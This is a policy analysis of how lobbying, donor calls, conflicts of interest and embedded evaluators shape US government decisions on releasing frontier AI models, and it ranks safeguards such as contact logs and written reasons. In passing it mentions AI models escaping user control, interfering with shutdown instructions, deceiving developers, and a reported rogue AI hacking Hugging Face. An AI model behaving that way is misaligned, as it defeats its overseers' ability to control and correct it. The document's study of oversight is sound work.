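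Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers with a conflict of interest recommended the worse of two prize draws. Of the people given this advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81% when the adviser did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, or when they could decide later or away from the adviser. Similarly, an official might do better to read about a caller's investments in a briefing note than to hear about them from the caller.

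These experiments are a limited guide to government because the participants were not experienced officials and the stakes were a few dollars. An official can also ask other people for advice. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to biased advice when they received unbiased advice at the same time, but only if both advisers' interests were clear and the bias was obvious. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, also found that disclosure helped when an unbiased adviser was available, and that having such an adviser mattered more than anything else he tested. Cain and Banker (2020) warn that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is plainly lying, while real advisers are often biased without meaning to be. A founder who tells officials that a rival's model is dangerous may likewise be biased but sincere.

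Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between being paid for accuracy and a riskier scheme that rewarded them if the other person guessed too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the scheme that created a conflict, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. A public financial report might likewise persuade a part-time adviser to sell shares in a lab before taking office. It would not have this effect on a founder, who is unlikely to sell the company to avoid a conflict when speaking informally with officials.

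All these experiments tested what happens when the person receiving advice learns that the adviser has a conflict of interest. A public contact log is different because it informs third parties, such as rivals and journalists, who can rebut the advice or embarrass whoever acted on it. The coin-jar result is therefore a good reason not to rely on warning officials about conflicts, but only weak evidence against publishing a log.

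### Published payments to doctors

Drug companies pay many doctors for talks, consulting and meals, and American law requires the companies to publish these payments. This is closer to a public contact log, because anyone can look up a doctor's payments. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on the effects. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. If doctors had only stopped favouring the brands of companies that paid them, generic prescriptions might have risen, so the law may have made doctors more cautious in general.

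The later federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors. Another study found a similar split in states that published payments, where doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less after disclosure and those who had accepted more received more. Perhaps doctors with little to gain decided that a free meal wasn't worth the embarrassment, while others found that publication did them no harm. A contact log might similarly discourage an investor from making a casual call about a model but have little effect on a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake.

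Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of patients had little or no concern about researchers' ties to drug companies. They add that when disclosure of health and safety information helps, it is usually because the people who must disclose change their behaviour, not because readers do. A log of industry contacts with officials could therefore deter some callers even if few people read it, as long as the callers thought a journalist might look. Rebutting what a caller said is harder, because someone who understands the subject has to read the entry while the decision is still open. AI labs employ people who could do this for decisions that affect them, but someone outside the labs would have to read the entries about dangers that all labs prefer to play down.

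Old entries in a log of officials' contacts with industry are still useful to investigators. If officials shortened a safety test in June, a congressional committee could later check who had called them in May and ask those people to testify about the conversations. The log would not prove that any call changed the decision.

### Secret tests and commercial secrets

The government has good reasons to keep some information about models out of a public log. A summary of a lab's argument about a test could reveal how to use the model in a cyberattack. The FCC's rule on *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings* exempts contacts that involve classified security information. This exception is modest for a telecoms regulator, but the same wording could exempt almost every important conversation about frontier models, because their benchmark is classified.

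Officials could instead divide each record into parts:

- **Published within days:** who spoke, for which organisation, on what date, and what they asked the government to do.
- **Published once the model is out:** the model's name, the length of the review and any delay that officials requested.
- **Kept in the government's file:** test results, attack methods and customer lists.

The government has already released information of this kind without revealing the secrets. Protect Democracy obtained a list of withheld records, which shows when officials wrote to labs about trusted partners but not which customers the officials cleared. But the government produced the list only after a lawsuit, when the decisions had already been made.

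Disclosure could also expose commercial secrets. If an entry showed that a lab had met the NSA about a new model, competitors could infer that a launch was near. Officials could wait until the release to publish the entry, but a rival would then learn of the meeting too late to respond. The delay would be especially unfair to a lab if someone had told the White House that its model was dangerous. Officials could solve most of the problem by promptly telling that lab about the claim, without telling the public.

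Officials may also use secrecy to hide ordinary lobbying. In rulemaking, they cannot as easily call an outsider's arguments part of their own private deliberations. The Justice Department's *Contacts Between the Office of Management and Budget and Executive Agencies*, a legal opinion about an earlier system of White House review, concluded that the protection for those deliberations does not cover the legal or policy views of people outside government. By that reasoning, officials should find it hard to justify withholding the edits that AI companies proposed to the review framework in the summer of 2026. But the opinion concerned regulations that courts can review, and the framework is voluntary, so the opinion does not settle whether officials can withhold the edits.

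Someone with a security clearance, such as an agency's inspector general or a member of a congressional intelligence committee, could compare the published record with the full file and report, without revealing what was in the test, whether officials had left out a call or classified a harmless request. The public would have to trust that person, but would no longer depend entirely on the officials who took the calls.

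## Rules that limit contact or move the decision

A public log would still let a founder call the White House about a rival's model. Stricter rules could forbid the call, bar officials with a stake in the decision from taking part in it, or give the decision to someone the founder cannot reach privately. All of these have drawbacks, and the US Constitution limits how far Congress can take them, especially since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

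### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period works by letting a former official's contacts and inside knowledge lose value. One year may be too short, since many of the official's old colleagues will still be in their jobs. But if a lab releases a new model every three months, a one-year ban covers four release decisions.

Some of the best evidence on the drawbacks of restricting officials' later jobs comes from the state commissions that set electricity prices. Marc Law and Cheryl Long's *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) compares states that have such restrictions with states that do not. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to move to the private sector afterwards, as intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. States choose whether to pass such laws, so other differences between them may explain part of these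 results. Similar restrictions could still leave a small AI testing centre with less expertise and staff who leave sooner.

In *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (2014), Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that fewer senior congressional staff became registered lobbyists after the 2007 restrictions on them took effect. But some may have done much the same work under different job titles, since d'Este and colleagues found growth in unregistered former staff.

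Contact bans still allow "strategic advice", in which a former official coaches a company's own lobbyists. President Biden tried to close this gap in 2021 by having his senior appointees pledge that, for a year after leaving, they would not help with lobbying they were barred from doing themselves. Trump revoked the pledge on the day he returned to office. It would have been hard to enforce anyway, because people outside the company rarely learn of such advice.

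Canada relies more on the length of its ban. Former ministers and senior officials may not lobby the federal government for five years, though those employed by a company may do some lobbying if it is not a significant part of their job. A five-year ban would outlast most of a former official's contacts in government, but it would also deter more of the specialists a testing centre wants to hire.

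### Selling shares and stepping aside

Divestment, which means selling the shares, removes an official's financial interest, while recusal only keeps the official out of decisions that could affect it. Recusal suits a large agency with many unrelated cases, but it works badly for frontier AI because so few companies compete. An evaluator with Anthropic shares would have to avoid evaluating Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's and Google's, because a delay to either competitor could help Anthropic, and that would leave her with little to do. Another problem is that if the head of a testing centre steps aside, the decision may fall to a deputy who hopes to please the head.

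Divestment is the better rule for people who test models or decide on releases. The Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already forbid many of their staff to own shares in companies the agencies regulate. With a flat ban, ethics lawyers don't have to judge whether a particular stake is large enough to matter.

The main objection is again that good people will stay away. A researcher leaving a lab may own shares in a private company that are hard to sell, and selling them can mean a large tax bill. Federal law lets full-time officials postpone the tax if ethics rules require them to sell and they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Otherwise, someone who sold $10 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about $2.4 million in federal tax. Special government employees, such as part-time advisers, do not qualify, so they have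 an extra reason to ask for a waiver. Congress could extend the relief to them.

The ELON MUSK Act, which Representative Mark Pocan introduced in February 2025, would bar special government employees from holding federal contracts. It could affect a lab executive whose company sells to the Pentagon, but it would not require a venture capitalist to sell his stakes in AI start-ups. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

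### Bans on private contact in pending cases

Some agencies forbid private conversations about a case while it is pending. Lawyers call these conversations ex parte contacts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission applies a ban when parties contest a matter such as a pipeline permit, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies one to contested reactor licences. The procedure is roughly as follows:

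1. Once the ban applies, outsiders may not privately discuss the merits with the commissioners or with staff who will help decide.
2. An official who receives a forbidden message puts it in the public file, or writes a summary if it was a call.
3. The other parties can reply.
4. The agency can penalise a party that broke the rule, in serious cases by ruling against it.

The energy commission publishes a list of forbidden contacts at least every two weeks. The nuclear regulator separates the staff who argue for one side of a case from those who advise the commissioners on it.

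Courts have sometimes required similar fairness outside formal cases. In the 1950s the FCC was deciding whether to move a television channel from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. The head of a company that stood to gain spoke privately to commissioners, took them to lunch and sent them turkeys at Christmas. In *Sangamon Valley Television v. United States* (1959), a federal appeals court threw out the decision because such private contacts were unfair when the commission was settling rival claims to a valuable privilege. Companies also compete for a valuable privilege when they seek a place on the list of trusted partners for a new model.

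Such a ban would stop a founder from privately asking the NSA's director to hold back a rival's model. It would not have covered David Sacks's call to Trump in May 2026, because that call concerned a general order rather than a particular case.

Government testers also have to talk to a lab's engineers, often several times a day. A workable ban would allow technical conversations if the staff kept notes, and it would exempt emergencies, as the energy commission's rule does. An agency can forbid private contact without holding a formal hearing, which can take months or years. A bigger problem is that a founder can evade a ban that covers only the NSA and the testing centre by calling a White House aide, who then calls the NSA.

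There is little evidence on whether bans change decisions. The main argument for bans is that people should be able to answer claims made against them. This is a good reason, but it doesn't show how many bad decisions a ban would prevent.

### Hearing rivals and outside experts

Officials can also hear from all sides instead of barring contact. Before asking a lab to delay a model, they would tell it what others had said about the model and give it, say, two working days to reply. If a lab asked for a shorter test, officials would seek an opposing view.

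In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when a decision maker can rely on information from parties with a stake in the outcome. In their model, the parties can hide facts but cannot lie about them. If their interests conflict sharply enough, one of them always has a reason to reveal what another is hiding, so even a decision maker who knows little can reach the right answer. This fails when all the parties want to hide the same thing, such as a weakness shared by all the labs' safety tests.

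Someone outside the industry has to be paid to make the case against the companies' position. Most American states fund a consumer advocate who argues against electricity companies when they ask to raise prices. A few outside scientists with security clearances could do the same in decisions about frontier models. Robertson's experiments with unbiased advisers suggest this would be worth funding.

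Rivals could abuse a right to be heard, raising weak objections to slow a launch. A two-day deadline would limit the delay to a small part of a 30-day review.

### Written reasons for overruling technical staff

A president or agency head may have good reasons to reject the testers' advice. The testers might find that a model is dangerous, and the official might still release it to hospitals because attackers already have something similar. Requiring officials to write down their reasons would make it harder for them to overrule staff as a favour.

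The Clean Air Act similarly requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain why when it proposes an air quality standard that differs from its scientific committee's advice. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal court sent the decision back in 2009 because the explanation was inadequate, and in 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12. The requirement worked, but it took six years and a court ruling. The AI order of June 2026 gives nobody a right to sue, so an inspector general or a congressional committee would have to check the explanations.

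Published reasons can also expose private contact. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. Ten of the agency's 11 outside advisers had voted against accepting one favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The reviews the FDA published showed that its own statisticians had objected too. A congressional investigation found that FDA staff and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email discussions in a year, and that the agency had not documented its contacts properly. None of this stopped the approval, but it gave Medicare and doctors grounds for caution, and Biogen later abandoned the drug.

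Officials can get around the duty by pressuring staff before the staff write anything. This is a real risk at the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose staff reportedly now answer informally to the White House. To prevent this, the testers would have to file their advice before political officials saw it.

### An insulated body with published criteria

The most ambitious safeguard would move release decisions from people who depend on the president to a board whose members serve fixed terms. The board would apply public criteria. It could publish the kinds of danger it looks for and the level of risk it accepts while keeping the test questions secret.

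The best-known evidence for insulating decision-makers from pressure comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no obvious harm to growth. Critics replied that voters' dislike of inflation may explain both the low inflation and the independent banks. The evidence is even weaker for AI, because inflation is easy to measure and nobody knows how to measure whether a release decision was right.

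Industry can also capture an insulated board, as Olney expected the railroads to do with their regulator. A board that dealt with only six AI companies would hear from the same few people for years, and the companies would have more reason to influence who sits on it. Voters would also find it hard to correct the board, because the presidents they elect would have little control over it.

The argument may now make little practical difference in the United States. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The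 Court's reasoning covers agencies that issue binding rules for private companies, decide cases about them or sue them, and would almost certainly cover a board that could block a lab's release.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, based on the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case. A new AI board would have no comparable historical tradition. The three dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get special treatment.

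Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", in a passage quoted by Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. That seems to allow a testing body that reports to Congress and has no power over companies. Such a body could publish its assessment of a model before the White House decided, but it would need access to the model, which labs might refuse.

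The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a quorum, or more votes than the president's party holds, before it acts. If a five-member board with three members from that party needed four votes, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree. If the president dismissed the other two members, the board could not act.

That deadlock would block all releases if labs needed the board's approval, but allow them all if the board had to vote to stop a release. In the second case, a company that wanted weak oversight might find it easiest to lobby against filling the vacancies.

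Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler change in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that don't comply. But the energy secretary answers to the president, so people who can call the president would have just as much reason to do so.

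### The right to petition and the president's freedom to consult

The First Amendment right to petition the government covers lobbying. Missouri had barred former state legislators and their staff from lobbying for two years after they left office. In *Miller v. Ziegler* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for a former legislator who challenged the ban, because the state had not shown that it needed the ban to prevent corrupt bargains or the appearance of them. A long cooling-off period for former AI officials could face the same objection.

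Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. The Supreme Court upheld lobbying registration in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), it held that the right to petition does not oblige officials to listen. A law barring the NSA's director from taking private calls about a model awaiting a decision would therefore be legally safer than one barring founders from making those calls.

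Restricting whom the president talks to is much harder. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court read the advisory committee law narrowly so that it would not cover lawyers who advised the president on choosing judges. Three justices would have held that applying the law to those lawyers was unconstitutional. A law that forbade the president to consult a friend about AI would probably fail in court.

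Whether Congress can limit calls from the White House to an agency is less clear. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) allowed the president and his staff to discuss a pollution rule privately with the Environmental Protection Agency. *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), however, held that the ban on private contact in formal cases applies to the president and his staff. In that case, a committee of senior officials had exempted timber sales in Oregon from protections for the spotted owl, and press reports said that the White House had pressed at least three members to vote for the exemption. Release decisions are not now formal cases, so only a new law could bring them under the ban. After *Slaughter*, courts may be less willing to shield an agency from the president, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general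 procedural rules for agencies.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have begun to let outside evaluators check their work from inside the company, which could reduce one kind of informal influence. A chief executive would have to be more careful about telling the White House that a model is safe if evaluators had seen the same tests and could contradict the claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best documented arrangements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has six staff at Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce (OpenAI's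 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Transluce's terms at OpenAI, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
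| What the lab can remove | Any non-public information | It can request cuts to non-public information |
| Results the evaluator may not publish | No whole category announced | Anything about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | Whether the lab made cuts and whether findings depended on them | The same, plus which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR's first report under these terms shows how much the right to make cuts can matter. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then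 removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the material could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the cuts leave readers to take the central estimate largely on trust.

The arrangement did not prevent disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning. The published disagreement suggests that Anthropic did not control the evaluators' conclusions.

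In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares an office building with some lab employees. This is the kind of closeness that Kwak blamed for lenient bank regulation. METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but the coin-jar experiments showed that disclosing a tie does not remove its effect.

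Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would help because no single lab could punish an evaluator by taking its business elsewhere.

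OpenAI's terms are tighter. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, and the pilot lasts only six weeks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Sam Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Altman had pledged on 12 September to provide employee-level access, which Transluce says it does not have.

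The restriction on internal models is the worst one for release decisions, because a model awaiting release is still internal and Transluce could not publish a warning about it in time. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms do not provide for sending them to the government. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators' findings have no influence on real decisions. If officials received the full findings, they could compare them with what the lab's executives had told them by phone.

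Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and those auditors may work under similar terms. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible. If so, a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who is not allowed to publish anything about its unreleased models. It is still unclear who can edit or block the auditors' reports, and whether the government will see them before the companies make cuts.

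## Which safeguards would matter for a release decision

A rule that makes government more honest in general may do nothing for a decision about one AI model. Officials have at most 30 days to review the model, the test results are secret, and the person trying to change the outcome may hold no government post. A safeguard is more useful for this task if:

1. it reaches people outside government, such as founders and donors;
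2. it acts before the decision, not only in a later inquiry;
3. it binds the White House as well as the agencies;
4. it works even when the test results are secret;
5. it costs little time and doesn't drive away people who understand the models.

The second condition is hard to meet because some decisions follow a call within hours. President Trump cancelled the signing of his AI order on the morning David Sacks phoned him. Three weeks later, on Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a weakness in Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted the model the next evening. A contact log due within two business days would have been too late both times.

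A log would have been a better safeguard for the GPT-5.6 release. OpenAI began a limited preview at the government's request on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That left 12 days for anyone to object to the restriction.

Secrecy may also keep a lab from answering a finding about its own model, unless officials write a version that its engineers can read. Someone with a security clearance can check the government's file, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the June order, points out that most lab staff have no clearance.

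### A hypothetical release

Suppose a lab called Alder plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public in April. The government could receive the model as early as 30 January.

Alder tests the model first and finds that it can sometimes break into a well-defended computer network. In February the Commerce Department's testers get a similar result. A former official who ran testing at the department until 14 months ago now works for Alder. She phones an old colleague and argues, perhaps correctly, that the testers set up their network badly, which made the attacks too easy. Her one-year ban on contacting the department has ended, and she never worked on this model for the government, so the call is probably legal.

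The NSA's director then decides whether this is a covered frontier model, after consulting the president's science adviser and others. A part-time adviser to the president owns shares in start-ups that build products on Alder's models. He tells the science adviser that the test result is marginal and that designating the model would slow the whole industry. Ethics law may bar him from taking part unless he has a waiver.

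The director designates the model anyway, and Alder and the government start choosing partners. A donor who gave $5 million to a committee supporting the president also runs a security company. He gets a call with a senior White House aide, asks for a place on the list and says that one of his competitors is unreliable. The Center for American Progress imagines a political version, in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access before an election.

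Ten days before Alder releases a model to the public, the chief executive of its rival Birch calls the White House. Birch has early access to the model as a trusted partner, and he says its engineers have bypassed the safeguards. Birch will launch its own model in three weeks. A White House aide phones Alder and asks it to delay the release by a month.

Influence can continue after the release too. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government restricted it.

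The table shows how each safeguard would affect these four people. The ban on private contact is the kind that agencies apply to contested cases, and here it covers the NSA and the testing centre.

| Safeguard | Former official | Part-time adviser | Donor | Rival's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer cooling-off period | Stops her call, but she can still coach Alder's staff | No effect until he leaves | No effect | No effect |
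| Divestment by part-time advisers | No effect | Removes his shares, not his opinions | No effect | No effect |
| Contact log published within days | Records her call | Records his call only if it covers part-time advisers | Records his call | Records his call, perhaps in time for Alder to answer |
| Ban on private contact | Limits her to technical points that the staff write down | No effect on talks inside the White House | No effect on calls to the White House | Stops calls to the NSA but not to the White House |
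| Written reasons | Testers must explain any change to their result | The director must explain any departure from the testers' advice | Officials must explain their choice of partners | The White House must tell Alder what the danger is |
| Decider set up by law, with published criteria | Little effect on calls to testers | Harder to use arguments outside the criteria | Only companies that meet the criteria qualify | A phone call is not enough to delay the model |

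Requiring officials to give written reasons is least effective against a donor's influence. If 40 companies could make good use of the model and there are only 20 places for partners, officials can find a respectable reason for choosing almost any of them. Published criteria for choosing partners would help more, especially if officials drew lots among the companies that met them.

### The calls of May 2026 under each safeguard

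A **longer cooling-off period** would probably not have stopped Sacks, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks and Musk had left their White House posts within the past year, so the length of the ban was not the problem, and Zuckerberg had not left a government job. A rule broad enough to cover Sacks would have to bar former advisers from giving the president their views even when they speak only for themselves, and courts would probably strike it down.

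**Divestment** would have forced Sacks to choose between his venture capital firm and the government job in early 2025. He reportedly did not want to leave the firm, so he might have turned the job down and called Trump as a friend instead. If he had sold everything and taken the job, he would probably have argued the same thing. An AFP story in The Jakarta Post quotes him as saying on his podcast in May that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because labs were already holding back the models concerned. Selling his shares would have given people less reason to distrust that argument, but it would not have stopped him from making it to Trump.

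A **contact log published within days** would have come too late for the cancellation, but it would have been available during the twelve days before Trump signed the revised order. The order's supporters would have learned little new from it about Sacks, since the press reported his call almost immediately. The log might have been more useful earlier in May, when companies were asking officials to cut the testing period from 90 days to 14, because outsiders could have argued against the request while officials were still drafting the order.

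The log would also have to cover the president's staff. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* describes the industry's appeals to sympathetic officials around Trump, which a list of his own calls would have missed.

Telling the officials in charge about Sacks's call the same day might have helped more than publishing anything. The call surprised Trump's staff, although they had answers to several of Sacks's objections. A rule could require aides to report such calls to those officials before a decision, but it would be much harder to require that of a president.

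A **written-reasons rule** would have made Trump's vague public complaint about the order more specific. Axios reported complaints from an industry source, who asked why the Treasury had a leading role and whether a 90-day review would stop labs from sharing models with allied governments. The signed order shortened the review but kept the Treasury's role. Written reasons might have shown whether either complaint mattered to Trump. They would not have made him sign, because a president needs no reason to leave an order unsigned and there was no technical finding for him to overrule.

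A **decision-maker established by law** would have made the most difference. If Congress had already created the review, Trump could not have stopped it by cancelling a ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded soon after the calls that stability on AI policy would have to come from Congress. The callers would still have had reasons to call, such as influencing who got the job or how the law defined a dangerous model. But they would have needed to persuade more people, and that would probably have taken longer than a morning.

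### Two bills that name a decider

Two proposals in Congress show what such a law could look like. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as the model helping with a cyberweapon or escaping its user's control.

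The secretary would have to make a written finding and state what the lab must do to get the order lifted. The order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The lab could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

The provision that matters most for informal influence would bar every federal official except the commerce secretary from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It comes closer to binding the White House than anything in the June order, but it leaves a large gap because a lab could still "agree" to a private request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The commerce secretary also answers to the president, as does the energy secretary in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

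The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require evaluators of the largest labs to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report their funding sources, but the sponsors' summary includes no duty to record who contacted the secretary about a model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped an earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers, who might have revealed a call that officials left out of a log. The bill went to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

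The other proposal, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a lab to limit or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as the model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. The lab would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department did not answer within five days, the order would stand, though the lab could still go to court.

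This bill would do little for an ordinary release decision, because the department could act only after something had gone wrong. It would also leave the choice to the administration (The Next Web, *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*).

### Calls for release and calls against a competitor

The former official and the part-time adviser in the hypothetical case both want Alder's model released with few conditions. The people a dangerous model might harm don't know about the calls, and Alder's rivals may prefer to stay quiet. A contact log might therefore prompt no reply.

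For these decisions, it matters more that the testers file their advice before political officials see it, and that someone outside the industry is responsible for arguing for caution. The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire could give a second opinion, but Stan reports that they have no set deadline, so a lab could release a model before they finish.

A call to hold back a competitor is easier to deal with, because the competitor knows its own model and is eager to reply. Officials only have to tell the competitor promptly what someone has said. The Fable case shows why telling it promptly is important and why banning such calls would be risky.

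Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call they had arranged about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The export controls followed that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

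Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company suffered, so Jassy was not simply attacking a rival. His call may have affected only when the government acted. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, describes him as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

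A complete ban on private contact could have kept a real warning from officials. Waiting two working days for Anthropic's reply would have left the model online over a weekend, which could have been dangerous if the weakness was as serious as officials thought. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that people could do the same things with other available models.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attack on a company the administration disliked. But officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Written reasons would have let officials show why they thought the danger was urgent, and let Anthropic test its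 claim about other models against a specific finding.

A better procedure would be to restrict the model briefly, give the lab written reasons at once and hear its reply while the restriction is in force. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the secretary issue a provisional order without notice if the danger left no time for it. But that order could last 45 days, which would greatly benefit a competitor if the warning were false. Five days seems long enough for a lab to check most claims about its safeguards. If officials did not respond to the lab's reply by then, the restriction should end. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order stays in force if the department does not respond.

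### Ranking the safeguards

The ranking below is for protecting a single release decision in the United States as of December 2026. "Evidence" means researchers have studied the safeguard itself, "analogy" means the support comes from another field, and "reasoning" means nobody has tested the argument.

| Rank | Safeguard | Why it ranks here | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testers file advice first; officials give the lab written reasons | Applies whoever called, and works however fast officials decide | Analogy with air pollution and drug approval; reasoning about speed |
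| 2 | Contact log that includes White House staff | Reaches all four people cheaply, but often too late | Analogy with drug companies' payments to doctors; reasoning about rebuttal |
| 3 | Decider set up by law, with published criteria | Could do the most, but needs Congress, and the president could probably dismiss the decider | Reasoning, with a weak analogy to central banks |
| 4 | Ban on private contact with the NSA and testing centre | Fair to rivals, but callers can go to the White House instead | Reasoning |
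| 5 | Divestment by part-time advisers | Removes one person's financial interest but not the person's access | Analogy with drug committees |
| 6 | Longer cooling-off period | Affects only former officials and may cost the government expertise | Evidence |

The cooling-off period ranks last, although it has the most direct research behind it. Researchers have good evidence that lobbyists' contacts are worth money to clients, and some evidence that restricting officials' later jobs reduces both the number who move to industry and the expertise in government. But a cooling-off period would affect only one of the four people in the hypothetical case, and she could still tell Alder's staff whom to call. Divestment has a similar limit, but it would rank higher for people who test models every day, because their shares could affect many decisions.

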